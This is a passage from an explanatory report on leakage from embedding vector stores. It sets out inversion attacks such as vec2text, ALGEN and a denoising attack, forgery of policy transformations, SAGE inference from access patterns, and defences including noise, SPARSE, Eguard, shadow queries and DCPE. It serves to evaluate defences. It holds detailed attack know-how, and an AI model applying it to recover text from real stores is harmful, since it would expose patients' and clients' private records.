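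Nouyep and colleagues did not try to turn the recovered embeddings into text, so these pair counts do not show how many pairs it would take to read the letters. ALGEN, using a similar conversion and 1,000 pairs, recovered some of the wording of web passages but far from all of it. Attribute inference, though, might need only the approximate embeddings.

Forging a query means transforming a new question so that it retrieves documents under the target policy. This was harder, probably because the forged query has to match the genuine stored vectors. For Trans-RAG, it took 500 pairs with MiniLM, 1,000 with MPNet and 1,800 with GTE-large. In this test, 1,800 pairs covered more than half of the target policy's 3,500 vectors, and an attacker who already has that many of the documents has less to gain from the rest. But 1,800 would be a small share of a store with 100,000 vectors under one policy.

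The marker design was the easiest to forge, requiring 200 to 300 pairs for every encoder. It uses the same rotation for all policies and changes only the marker. A user can learn the rotation from documents they are allowed to read, and then needs only one pair from the target policy to learn its marker. Adding the marker to Trans-RAG made neither attack harder.

### How would anyone get the pairs?

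Nouyep and colleagues acknowledge that a host would not normally have aligned pairs for the target policy. They present the attacks as a test of how much protection remains once such pairs leak.

In the hospital's case, the two halves of a pair are held by different parties. The host has vectors but no letters, while a doctor who has left the psychiatric team may remember or have kept some letters but has never seen a stored vector. Even if they worked together, they would have to know which vector belonged to which letter. Nouyep and colleagues also assume that users can obtain pairs for their own policy through the normal interface, but this requires the interface to return stored vectors, and a chat assistant normally returns text. If the hospital's server is sound and nobody colludes with the host, neither attack can begin.

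A few hundred pairs is not many, though. At ten chunks per letter, 300 pairs come from only 30 letters. Every document under a policy, past or future, has the same transformation, so a small leak puts all of them at risk. With metadata filters, a leak of 30 letters exposes only those letters. Filters also block a doctor's access as soon as the hospital removes her from the team, whereas anything she has learned about the team's transformation stays useful until the hospital changes the key.

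The weakness is not new. Nouyep and colleagues cite research from 2006 and 2008 on recovering data from distance-preserving transformations. They add that pairs may not be necessary, since other researchers have aligned embedding spaces without them, as in the vec2vec experiments. Nouyep and colleagues did not test this against policy transformations.

### What the clusters reveal

The host can work out which vectors share a policy without any pairs. Nouyep and colleagues grouped the stored vectors with k-means, which puts nearby vectors together, and compared the groups with the real policies. The table's clustering score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. It was 1.00 for every combination of design and encoder except DCPE with MiniLM, which scored 0.97.

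With a marker, the isolation condition guarantees that stored documents cluster by policy, because the formulas for a query and a document also apply to two stored documents. If M² = 3, two documents under the same policy always have a similarity of at least 0.50, and two under different policies never exceed 0.25. Rotations also cluster documents by policy, because ordinary embeddings tend to form a single clump, and rotating each policy's vectors differently turns each policy's clump in a different direction.

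Liu and colleagues report the same pattern as a success. Before the transformation, 35% of a document's 20 nearest neighbours came from its own organisation, and afterwards all of them did. This grouping is harmless in Trans-RAG as designed, because each organisation has its own store and the grouping is not secret, but it matters when many policies share one store.

The clusters have no labels, but the host can see how many policies there are, how many documents each covers and how fast each is growing. It can also see which cluster a query's results come from. A law firm's host might notice a small new cluster that somebody searches every evening, and connect it with press reports of a merger. If the host knew from another source that one vector concerned a patient of the addiction clinic, it could infer that the rest of that cluster came from the clinic too.

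Ordinary stores often reveal more than these clusters do. The unprotected vectors scored 0 only because nothing in or beside them recorded a policy. With metadata filters, the host can usually read the owner or role next to each vector, and with separate indexes it can see the grouping directly. Visible clusters are therefore no reason to go back to filters, but they are a problem for an owner who expected the transformation to hide which documents belong together.

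The transformation also keeps much of the arrangement of embeddings within each policy, since search depends on it. Liu and colleagues found that 28% of a document's original nearest neighbours were still among its nearest afterwards. Only the 35% that came from the same organisation could remain, so about four in five of those did. A host could use this to group one department's letters by subject, although it would not know what the subjects were.

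### Repairs and stolen keys

Nouyep and colleagues suggest several precautions but did not test them. The trusted server could authenticate each query before it reaches the store, so that a user who had learned a transformation could not submit forged queries directly. This would stop a dishonest user acting alone, but the attack assumes that the host is helping, and the host can run any search on its own copy of the vectors. Authentication also moves part of the permission check back outside the embeddings.

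Changing the keys regularly would limit how many pairs an attacker could collect under any one key, but the server would have to transform every vector again, and the host could keep the old copy. Rebuilding a store of a million documents from scratch took Liu and colleagues about seven and a half hours. A plain rotation also preserves the similarities within a policy whichever key the server uses, so someone with the old copy could still recognise the new one.

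For owners who mainly want confidentiality, Nouyep and colleagues suggest cryptographic search instead. The choice of encryption matters, because in their tests an attacker with pairs could undo DCPE about as easily as the other schemes. They write that they know of no commercial product that uses the implementations they tested. That is doubtful for DCPE, because they cite the documentation of Cloaked AI, an IronCore Labs product, as their source for it.

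Almost no one else has published attacks on permissions that apply to whole groups of vectors. Han and colleagues ran none, and Liu and colleagues tried only searches with the wrong key. The evidence on whether attackers can learn the transformations therefore comes mostly from one team, which used one medical collection and no commercial encoders.

*Ghost Vectors* (2026), the study of deleted records mentioned earlier, also tested a secret rotation-like transformation of the vectors. It reduced the ROUGE-L of reconstructed text from about 21 out of 100 to 7, but the score rose to about 22 once the attacker had read the key from the server's configuration. The hospital therefore has to keep its keys on a machine the host does not control. Intruders like those at Qdrant would then have found transformed vectors in recognisable clusters, but no keys.

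## Does adding noise or otherwise altering embeddings protect them?

Light random noise stopped the inversion attacks of 2023 with almost no loss in search quality, but it does not stop an attack designed to remove the noise. Heavier noise protects more but lowers search quality. Researchers have responded by altering embeddings more selectively or replacing them altogether. They have tested only two of these newer defences against attackers who knew about the defence, and both tests were narrow.

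The owner adds noise, in the form of random numbers, to each embedding before uploading it and keeps no record of those numbers. Unlike the secret transformations in the last section, this method has no key to steal.

### Why noise disturbs inversion more than search

The usual method adds a separate random number to each number in the embedding, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The noise level σ is the typical size of these additions. With d = 768 numbers and σ = 0.01, the whole vector moves by about σ√d = 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, which is more than a quarter of its length if the vector has length 1.

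This movement barely affects search results, because a chunk's score changes only by how far its vector moves along the query's direction, typically about 0.01. A shift that small would not reorder the two chunks in the first section's example, which scored 0.96 and 0.60. Only chunks with nearly equal scores might swap places.

Inversion depends on much finer differences. Two sentences that differ only in "March" and "April" might have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which puts their vectors about 0.2 apart. The noise moves a vector further than that, so an attack like vec2text can't reliably use such small differences to correct its guesses.

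The noise hasn't erased the difference between the two sentences, though. It moves the vector in a random direction, and only about 0.01 of the movement lies along the line between their embeddings. An attacker who had both sentences and the encoder could tell almost every time which one the hospital had stored. Light noise makes it hard to find the right wording but does little to stop someone from confirming a guess.

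### What epsilon promises

Differential privacy gives a bound on what any attacker can learn, including one with methods nobody has invented yet. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* defines the local version, in which the owner randomises the data before anyone else sees it and so need not trust the host. A randomised method M satisfies it if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

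Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Any given vector in the store is at most e^ε times as likely to be produced from one letter as from another. Seeing the vector can therefore change a thief's odds on any suspicion about the letter by at most that factor. The table shows this limit for a thief who initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a vector came from a particular letter.

| Epsilon | Largest shift in the odds | Suspicion can rise from 0.1% to |
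|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 13% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 96% |

At an epsilon of 10, differential privacy guarantees very little protection. A method may still protect embeddings better than that in practice, because the guarantee is a worst-case bound.

This definition is too strict for search, because if any two texts had to produce nearly indistinguishable vectors, a search could not tell a letter about lithium from an invoice. Research on embeddings therefore mostly uses a relaxed version, metric differential privacy, which replaces e^ε with e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d is the distance between the two inputs. With an epsilon of 10, the factor is e² ≈ 7 for two vectors 0.2 apart and e¹² ≈ 163,000 for two vectors 1.2 apart. Such noise would make it hard to tell whether the letter said March or April, but its subject would still be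 clear.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives no such privacy guarantee. If two vectors are 0.2 apart, seeing the noisy version typically shifts the odds of which one was the original by a factor of e^(0.2² / (2 × 0.01²)) = e²⁰⁰. The noise protects embeddings only if no one has built an attack that works despite it.

### Gaussian noise against vec2text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, the 2023 paper that introduced vec2text, tested noise as a defence. Its results, as reported in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, made a strong case for it. With the GTR encoder, noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01 left search quality (mean nDCG@10) around 0.3, while 0.1 reduced it to about zero. An inversion model trained on clean vectors failed on noisy ones.

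Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, measured both privacy protection and retrieval quality on one collection, SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts. They cut the abstracts to 32 tokens, encoded them with GTR and ran the published vec2text model on the embeddings. ROUGE-1 in the table measures shared words regardless of order.

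| Noise level | Search quality (nDCG@10) | Change in search quality | vec2text, BLEU | vec2text, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | none | 80.2 | 93.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | −0.4% | 55.0 | 84.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | −5.4% | 5.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.206 | −15.1% | 1.5 | 22.0 |

A noise level of 0.01 looks like an excellent trade-off between protection and search quality here. Among the ten collections that Feng and colleagues tested, search quality fell most on SciFact, and the loss on the full-length abstracts was under 2%. Later papers have mostly adopted 0.01 as the standard setting.

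### Attacks that tolerate noise

Gaussian noise is not an effective defence against ZSinvert, an attack that searches for text whose embedding is close to the stolen one, according to a 2025 paper by the attack's developers. Their tests assumed that the attacker could still run the clean encoder, which is realistic if the encoder is public. For the GTR encoder, token F1 was 54 out of 100 without noise, 52 at a noise level of 0.001 and 54 at 0.01. Scores for three other encoders were similarly flat. At 0.1, scores fell to between 30 and 38, but the vectors were also useless for search.

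*Denoising-Aware Inversion* reran ZSinvert a year later and got a very different result. At a noise level of 0.01 on GTR, token F1 was 15 and BLEU was 1.3. Part of the gap may be because attackers in the rerun could query only an interface that adds noise to every vector it returns. The two studies also used different texts. Until someone isolates the cause, ZSinvert is uncertain evidence against noise as a defense.

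ALGEN, which converts stolen vectors into the attacker's own embedding space using leaked pairs, also withstood light noise. In tests on short sentences encoded with OpenAI's ada-002, the ROUGE-L score of the reconstructed text fell from 38 to 36 at a noise level of 0.01 and to 21 at 0.05, while random vectors scored about 12. The noise did more harm to legitimate use. A classifier that judged how two sentences were related was right 74.5% of the time on clean vectors, 67% at 0.01 and 49.5% at 0.05. Ada-002 vectors have 1,536 numbers, so the same noise level moves them further than it moves GTR's.

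In the same tests, shuffling each vector's numbers in a fixed secret order reduced ROUGE-L only to 34. ALGEN learns its conversion from leaked pairs, so the conversion accounts for the shuffle.

Noise calibrated for metric differential privacy gave much better protection, with the attack's ROUGE-L score between 11 and 13 at every epsilon from 1 to 12. Random vectors score just as high, so the attack had probably recovered nothing, although the ALGEN paper counts this as a remaining risk because it is more than a quarter of the undefended score. The paper also reports that classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy at an epsilon of 12. That would be the best result for noise in any of these studies, but it comes from test sets of 200 examples and concerns classification, not search.

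Two other attacks add little on this question. BeamClean (2025) estimates the noise and uses a language model to work out the likely words, but it targets the per-token vectors that some systems send to a remote model, not the single vector per chunk that a store holds. Zero2Text recovered little from vectors disrupted by random noise, so strong enough noise defeats it.

### An attack that removes the noise

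*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, published in August 2026, begins by explaining why vec2text fails when the attacker can get embeddings only through a noisy interface. The stolen vector and the embedding of each guess both carry their own noise. The attack uses the difference between them to correct the guess, and that difference contains noise of about √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. As the guess improves, the useful part of the difference shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so the attack ends up correcting for noise.

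The new attack cleans both vectors before comparing them. This works because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, as described in the last section, while noise spreads evenly over all directions. Much of the noise therefore pushes a vector to places where the embedding of a real text would not lie.

The attacker trains a network to remove the noise without ever seeing a clean vector. If the noise is Gaussian and its size is known, a statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate lets the attacker estimate a denoiser's average error from the noisy vectors alone. The attacker can find the noise size to within about 1% by requesting the embedding of the same text ten times.

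The denoiser removed less noise than one might expect. It cut the average squared error by 29% for GTR-base and 24% for GTE-base. That was enough to change the outcome for 32-token texts at a noise level of 0.01:

| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, token F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text on clean vectors | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| vec2text trained on clean vectors, used on noisy ones | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
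| vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
| Denoising attack | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |

The attack also worked on kinds of text it was not trained on. On medical exam questions its BLEU was 48.7, compared with 66.9 for vec2text on clean vectors. On news articles, which are longer, its BLEU was only 7.9, but vec2text reached just 10.2 on clean vectors.

Raising the noise level to 0.02 did not help much. The attack, which was trained for a level of 0.01, still had a BLEU of 39.7 and a token F1 of 72. The paper does not measure search quality, but the same noise level reduced it by about 15% in Feng and colleagues' test. An owner who accepted that loss would therefore still leave most of the words in a short text recoverable. Nobody has published measurements of both text recovery and search quality for levels between 0.02 and 0.1, where a workable compromise would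 have to lie.

The evidence covers two open encoders and texts of about 25 words, so it does not show that paragraphs are equally exposed. However, the test was hard on the attacker, because someone who steals vectors made with a public encoder can also use that encoder to produce clean ones.

Owners who use noise anyway should draw it only once for each vector. If a system adds fresh noise each time it releases a vector, an observer can collect the copies and average them. Averaging 100 copies reduces a noise level of 0.01 to 0.001, at which ordinary vec2text had a BLEU of 55.

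### Aiming the noise at sensitive words

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms*, a February 2026 paper, describes SPARSE, a method that adds most of the noise to the parts of an embedding that encode chosen concepts. A hospital, for example, might want to hide the diagnosis in a letter but not mind if a thief learns that the letter mentions a clinic appointment.

The owner lists the sensitive words, such as names or diseases. The software takes sentences that contain them, makes copies with those words deleted, and embeds both versions. It learns which of the embedding's numbers best distinguish the originals from the copies. It adds more noise to those numbers and less to the others, keeping the overall amount fixed.

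The researchers compared SPARSE with noise of equal size in all directions, using vec2text as the attack. The table shows the results on FiQA, a collection of financial questions. Leakage is the share of sensitive words the attack recovered.

| Epsilon | Leakage, even noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Search quality, even noise | Search quality, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.6% | 8.5% | 10.6 | 14.9 |
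| 10 | 35.2% | 31.6% | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 55.7% | 53.4% | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 40 | 68.9% | 68.1% | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| No noise | 77.4% | 77.4% | 33.6 | 33.6 |

SPARSE was better in every row, but usually by only a few points. Cutting the leakage by more than half, to 32%, still lowered search quality by 30%. At the setting that left search almost intact, the attack recovered more than half of the sensitive words.

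The gains were larger on clinical notes. At an epsilon of 10, recovery of words that gave the patient's sex fell from 88% to 28%, compared with 43% when the noise was spread evenly. Recovery of diseases fell from 70% to 18%, compared with 23% for evenly spread noise. These figures count recovered words, so they are weak evidence about attribute inference.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than "private" suggests. SPARSE measures distance on a stretched scale, where differences in the directions that get less noise count for more. In directions the method treats as wholly insensitive, the exponent in the guarantee can be a thousand times larger than with noise spread evenly across directions, which is effectively no guarantee. This is by design, since the owner chose to leave those directions alone, but it means that a fact nobody thought to list as sensitive gets little protection.

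These epsilons also can't be carried over to other systems. By the paper's formula, the noise added to a 768-number vector at an epsilon of 10 has an average length of 768/10 ≈ 77. GTR's vectors have length 1, so noise that large would make search useless, yet search kept 70% of its quality. The vectors or the noise must have been on a different scale.

The researchers tried three attacks. At an epsilon of 5, vec2text recovered 4% of the sensitive words in a set of general sentences, while a simple classifier that predicts which words are present, like Song and Raghunathan's, recovered 18%. An owner who tested only against vec2text would overestimate the protection. In the paper's "white-box" experiment, the defender knows the attack, and the main experiments include no attacker trained specifically to undo SPARSE's uneven noise.

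### Secret scaling

In 2024, Zhuang and colleagues proposed defending embeddings by multiplying all stored vectors and queries by the same secret number. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but an inversion model trained on unscaled vectors receives inputs whose magnitudes differ from those in its training data.

Feng and colleagues point out that normalising a vector, which means dividing it by its own length, undoes this completely. For any positive secret number c,

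cv / ‖cv‖ = v / ‖v‖

Feng and colleagues treat secret scaling as equivalent to no defence, which is correct for encoders whose vectors all have length 1, because dividing a scaled vector by its length recovers the original. For example, scaling (0.6, 0.8) by 7 gives (4.2, 5.6), which has length 7, and dividing by 7 returns the original. An attacker doesn't need to know the secret number or any aligned pairs.

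### A learned transformation

Eguard passes each embedding through a neural network that the owner trains to discard the wording and keep what the application needs. Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, express the goal through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(x; ê) = H(x) − H(x | ê)

Here H(x) is the uncertainty about the text x before anyone sees the protected vector ê, and H(x | ê) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a text takes 480 bits to specify and someone who has the vector is still missing 470 of them, the mutual information is 10 bits. Training lowers an estimate of the mutual information while keeping the vectors accurate on a task.

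The reported results for this defence are far better than for noise. On vectors from T5, an open encoder, the attack's token F1 fell from 94–98 to 4–5 out of 100. Accuracy on finding a matching question fell only from 96.9% to 96.7%, while two defences based on differential privacy reduced it to about 50%. Protection was similar for vectors from three OpenAI encoders.

The conference paper says that Eguard resists adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. A longer version, *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (2024), describes the experiment, in which the attacker had the protective network. One attack trained an inversion model on vectors that had passed through the network and reached an F1 of about 6. Another trained a second network to reverse the protection and recovered less than 8% of the tokens.

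This is the right kind of test, but it covered only sentiment analysis of film reviews. Whether a review is positive is one bit of information, so a network can discard nearly everything else without losing accuracy. A hospital's vector store has to support questions that nobody has thought of yet, so its vectors must keep every subject a doctor might ask about. Matching similar questions is closer to real search, but the researchers did not test adaptive attackers on vectors trained for that task. Protection and accuracy also dropped when they used the network with an encoder it had not been trained on.

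Eguard does not address attribute inference either. A classifier using the protected vectors still identified a review's sentiment correctly 93.8% of the time. The vectors' owner wants that accuracy, but a thief with some labelled examples could train the same classifier.

### Hiding the query

Some stores run the provider's own encoder, so the user has to send each question as readable text. *Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called STEER that avoids this. The user embeds the question with a small open encoder on their own machine and converts the result into an approximate vector in the provider's space. The user fits the conversion beforehand by least squares, using harmless public texts that both encoders have embedded. ALGEN also uses least squares, to help an attacker recover text from stolen vectors.

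Search quality drops only slightly. He et al. report that recall@100 usually fell by less than 5%, although the conversion was trained on a different collection. The provider doesn't have to change anything.

The privacy argument is much weaker. The provider can try to invert the approximate vector as an imperfect copy of the question's true vector, since the two must be close for the search to work. This requires neither the user's encoder nor the conversion, which He and colleagues reason the provider would have to guess from a practically unlimited number of possibilities. They rely on the remaining error to spoil the inversion, and they designed STEER only for a provider who does not know how the user made the vector.

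STEER also leaves the stored documents unchanged. The provider can see which ones each query returns, so if a query returns three leaflets on lithium, the provider can infer the subject without inverting the query's embedding.

### Storing questions instead of documents

Feng and colleagues' own defence, from September 2026, removes the documents' embeddings from the store. For each document, a language model writes ten questions that the document could answer, and the store holds the embeddings of these "shadow queries" in random order. The system matches a user's question to the nearest stored question, then looks up that stored question's document in a separate table.

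Search still worked well. Across ten collections, nDCG@10 changed by between −0.075 and +0.038, and on full-length SciFact abstracts it rose from 0.592 to 0.649. This required storing ten vectors per document instead of one. With a single question per document, search quality on the shortened SciFact abstracts dropped by 28%.

With either defence, vec2text's reconstructions shared far fewer words with the original documents. The average ROUGE-1 score was 91 without a defence, 40 with noise at 0.01 and 27 with shadow queries. The comparison used standard vec2text, so the noise was not tested against a denoising attack.

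Feng and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and the same language model. Starting from one stored vector, this attacker picks the nine most similar ones as probably coming from the same document, inverts all ten, and has the model reconstruct a document from the results. The average ROUGE-1 rose to 34, and the maximum was 45. The attack gained little because a document's questions cover different aspects of it, so their vectors are not always close together.

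The shuffled order matters only if the thief does not also take the table that links questions to documents. With the table, the thief would not need to guess which vectors belong together. A document's ten questions contain 48% to 80% of its words, depending on the collection, so perfect inversion and grouping would recover much more than the test did.

Overlap with the document is also a lenient measure of this defence. One of the paper's example questions asks whether a particular protein reduces tumour burden in multiple myeloma, which reveals most of what the abstract found. If a hospital's store held the question "Why did the patient stop taking lithium in March?", a thief who inverted its embedding would recover little of the full letter's text but would still learn the drug and the month.

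### Differential privacy in the answers

The defences described so far protect vectors that someone might copy. Differential privacy can also protect documents from people who only read an assistant's answers. In this case the operator holds the real documents and adds randomness while producing each answer, so users and patients have to trust the operator.

The formula is the same, but x and x′ are now two versions of the whole collection, identical except that one lacks a single document. An answer must be almost as likely without the discharge letter as with it, whatever the reader already knows. A membership inference attack's true positive rate can therefore be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. At an epsilon of 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of absent documents can find at most 0.27% of the stored ones. At 5 it could find up to 15%, and at 10 it could find all of them.

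Adding noise to the ranking of passages is not enough, because the language model could repeat whatever passage the search selects. One solution is to divide the retrieved passages into many separate groups and have the model propose the next word of the answer from each group. The system counts these proposals as votes, adds noise to the counts, and picks the word with the highest result. Each passage is in only one group, so it can change only one vote.

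Suppose a doctor asks which side effects patients report on lithium. If 40 of 50 groups produce "tremor", the noise will hardly ever change the result. If she asks when one patient stopped taking it, only the group with that patient's letter can produce "March", and the noise will probably outweigh that vote. A better design would not remove this limit, because differential privacy requires that the answer be nearly the same without the letter. Differentially private answers therefore suit questions about many records, not the questions about a single record that doctors mostly ask.

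Each answer also uses up part of the guarantee. Under the simplest accounting rule, the epsilons of the answers add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 each allow the same shift in the odds as one answer at 10. At 0.1 per answer, the 30-question membership attack described earlier would reach a total of 3, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 20. At 1 per answer it would reach 30, which gives no useful protection. The epsilons also add up within an answer if the system votes on every word. With more careful accounting, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, but there is a small probability that the bound fails.

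When the total privacy loss reaches the operator's limit, the system must stop drawing on the documents, or the guarantee no longer holds. Giving each user a separate allowance does not solve this, because two users who compare their answers have used two allowances on the same letter. If the guarantee covers one document, the bound for a patient with ten letters in the store is ten times the stated epsilon.

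None of this protects the store itself. Its vectors and text remain unaltered, so a thief who copies them, or a hosting company that can read them, does not need to query the system.

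## Does encrypting the vectors stop the leakage?

Encryption prevents inversion only while the vectors stay encrypted. Disk encryption protects a stolen backup but not a running database, which normally has to decrypt its vectors to search them. Several methods let a server search vectors it cannot read, but most still reveal to the server which records each query returns. In tests published in November 2026, a server with only this information and the subjects of 1% of the records sorted encrypted news articles by subject with 84% accuracy.

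### Encryption at rest

Encryption at rest means a database writes only encrypted data to disk. The usual method is AES, a standard cipher whose output looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. A thief who steals a disk or backup but not the key can't read the vectors, and so can't invert them.

AES also turns nearly identical vectors into unrelated bytes, so a server can't find neighbours among the encrypted vectors. MongoDB, a database company, explains that traditional systems must decrypt data before processing it, which leaves a readable copy in memory. According to its documentation, the vector database SimpleVecDB encrypts its search index on disk, decrypts it when a program opens the database, and then searches the readable copy. Decrypting an index of 10,000 vectors takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. The documentation says that encryption adds nothing to search time, which is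 true because the index has already been decrypted by then. SimpleVecDB sometimes decrypts the index into a temporary file, which puts a readable copy back on the disk.

Cyborg, which sells an encrypted vector database called CyborgDB, points out that an intruder who controls the server can copy the readable vectors from its memory, and that one with a stolen access key can read them through the database's own interface. Encryption at rest would not hinder either intruder.

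### Decrypting only what a query needs

CyborgDB reduces how many vectors are readable at any moment. It groups the vectors into clusters and encrypts each vector under its own key. To search, the client finds the clusters closest to the query and sends the server what it needs to decrypt only those clusters. The server then decrypts and scores the vectors in them. According to Cyborg, the client can decrypt the vectors instead, so that the server never holds a readable one, but then the server has to send the client all the candidates.

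Cyborg's guide to inversion says that embeddings are "never stored or processed in plaintext", but its *Security Overview* makes an exception for "the candidates being scored". Because of this exception, an intruder who watched the server's memory for a few weeks could collect the vectors that people search most often. Cyborg's *Threat Model* also lists statistical attacks on large numbers of queries as a remaining risk.

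The company claims more than 10,000 queries per second at 95% recall. It reports that inversion models recovered nothing from its store, as one would expect of any data encrypted with AES. That test covers theft of the stored data but not an attacker who reads the server's memory.

### Scrambling that keeps distances

DCPE, the distance-preserving encryption that Nouyep and colleagues attacked, keeps vectors scrambled even while the server searches them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, describe a version that replaces an embedding x with

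c(x) = s·x + η

Here s is a secret number and η is a random vector no longer than sβ/4, where β sets the strength of the noise. The client encrypts each query the same way. The noise in the query and the stored vector together can change the distance between them by at most sβ/2. So if one chunk is closer to the query than another by more than β, it stays closer after encryption.

In the first section's example, the query is about 0.28 from the first chunk and 0.89 from the second, a gap of 0.61. A β of 0.4 is certain to preserve their order, but a β of 1.6 might not.

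The server runs an ordinary search on the scrambled vectors, so DCPE adds little time or traffic. Its main drawback is lower accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues measured on Quiver, an open-source vector database that supports DCPE. Recall@100 was about 99% at a β of 0.02, 94% on the three text collections at 0.4, and between 69% and 77% at 1.6.

The secret number adds little protection, because the host can undo it in much the same way as the secret scaling in the last section, so most of the protection has to come from the noise. At a β of 1.6, the noise moves a length-1 vector by about 0.4, which for a 768-number embedding equals a Gaussian noise level of about 0.014. The denoising attack described earlier still recovered most of the words in short texts at the higher level of 0.02. Its developers did not try it on DCPE, but the two kinds of noise are almost the same with this many dimensions.

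Cloaked AI, IronCore Labs' commercial version of DCPE, also shuffles the numbers in each vector into an order that depends on a key. The company's documentation page *Embedding attacks* claims that the shuffle is enough to make inversion basically useless. The company tested its encryption with the generative attack GEIA, trained on unencrypted vectors, and reports that the recovered information was severely degraded. That attack does not try to undo the encryption.

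Nouyep and colleagues used aligned pairs to attack the encryption, and the attack worked against IronCore Labs' own software. The company's claim is therefore reasonable if a thief has only the vectors, but not if the thief also has a few hundred of the originals. The company acknowledges that stronger settings make searches less accurate.

### What the returned records reveal

A server that cannot read any vector may still see the identifiers of the records it returns. Zhang and colleagues showed that this access pattern can reveal what the records are about. Their attack, SAGE, measures how often two records appear in the same results. If Q_a is the set of queries that returned record a, the link between records a and b has the weight

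|Q_a ∩ Q_b| / |Q_a ∪ Q_b|

This is the number of queries that returned both records divided by the number that returned at least one of them. The paper's example has seven encrypted medical records and five queries, each returning three records:

| Query | Records returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 |

Queries 1 and 2 returned both record 1 and record 2, while query 3 returned only record 2. The two records share two of three queries, so their link has a weight of 2/3. Records 5 and 6 always appear together, so their link has a weight of 1. Records 4 and 5 share one of four queries, so their link has a weight of 1/4. The strong links form two groups, records 1 to 4 and records 5 to 7.

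The server does not yet know which category each group represents. SAGE can label the groups in two ways. If the server knows roughly how common each category is, perhaps from published hospital statistics, it matches the larger group to the more common category. If it knows the categories of a few records, it spreads those labels along the strong links. For example, if it knows that record 2 is from cardiology and record 6 is from dermatology, it would label records 1 to 4 as cardiology and 5 to 7 as dermatology. It could also infer that query 5 was about dermatology, because two of its three results were.

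Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE on collections of about 7,000 to 100,000 records, with 2,000 queries that each returned 100 records. The table shows how often the attack categorized a record correctly.

| Collection | Categories | Guessing the commonest | Knowing only proportions | Knowing 1% of labels | Knowing 1% of labels, DCPE search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
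| Yahoo Answers (questions) | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

By the measure used earlier for attribute inference, an attacker who knew 1% of the labels closed 71% of the gap between guessing and perfect inference on AG News and 41% on the medical questions. The attack also identified the categories of the queries with 87% accuracy on AG News and 53% on the medical questions. Most of this information is easy to extract, since copying the label of the most strongly linked known record was right for 80% of the news articles and 40% of the medical questions.

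Knowing only the proportions is much less useful. Even on AG News, the attack's accuracy varied by about 18 points from run to run. On the medical questions and images, it did worse than always guessing the most common category. SAGE often found sensible groups there but misnamed them. On the medical questions, its names were right for 7.3% of records, while the best possible naming of the same groups would have been right for 31.6%.

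The DCPE column comes from Quiver at a β of 1.6. The noise replaced at least about a quarter of the correct results, but the attack with known labels lost less than one percentage point, probably because the wrong results were usually from the same category as the right ones. A host can also compare the scrambled vectors with each other without waiting for queries, so SAGE is more worrying for stronger schemes that hide the distances but not the identifiers.

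The attack becomes more accurate with more observed queries. Between 100 and 4,000 queries, accuracy with known labels rose from 80% to 85% on AG News, from 51% to 66% on Yahoo Answers and from 33% to 50% on the medical questions. However, each query returned 100 records, far more than most RAG systems fetch. A query that returns 100 records links 4,950 pairs of records, compared with only ten pairs when it returns five records. Zhang and colleagues found that returning more records helped the attack at first, but accuracy then levelled off or fell on some collections. The host of an ordinary RAG store would therefore probably need to observe many more queries to reach the same accuracy.

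The known labels may be harder to get. In the medical collection, 1% means the attacker knows the categories of 1,000 records and can match them to their identifiers. A hospital's hosting provider would not normally have these labels, though it would need only the category of each letter, not its text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels would be easy to get for an encrypted store of research papers that keeps the papers' public identifiers.

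Giving every record a new but permanent identifier doesn't help, because the links stay the same. Changing the identifiers regularly can help if the server can't match the old ones to the new. In a simulation that assumed this, with a change every 50 to 500 queries, the attack version given only proportions did worse than guessing the most common category on AG News and Yahoo Answers. The version given known labels lost much of its accuracy if the attacker could recognise the known records only before the first change. The simulation didn't test a working defence, and a real server might match records by other means.

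### Searching without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. For the query (0.6, 0.8) and the chunk (0.8, 0.6) from the first section, the server multiplies the encrypted 0.6 by 0.8 and the encrypted 0.8 by 0.6, then adds the results. It gets an encrypted 0.96, the cosine similarity, without learning the query or the score. Schemes that can also multiply two encrypted numbers let the owner hide the stored vectors too.

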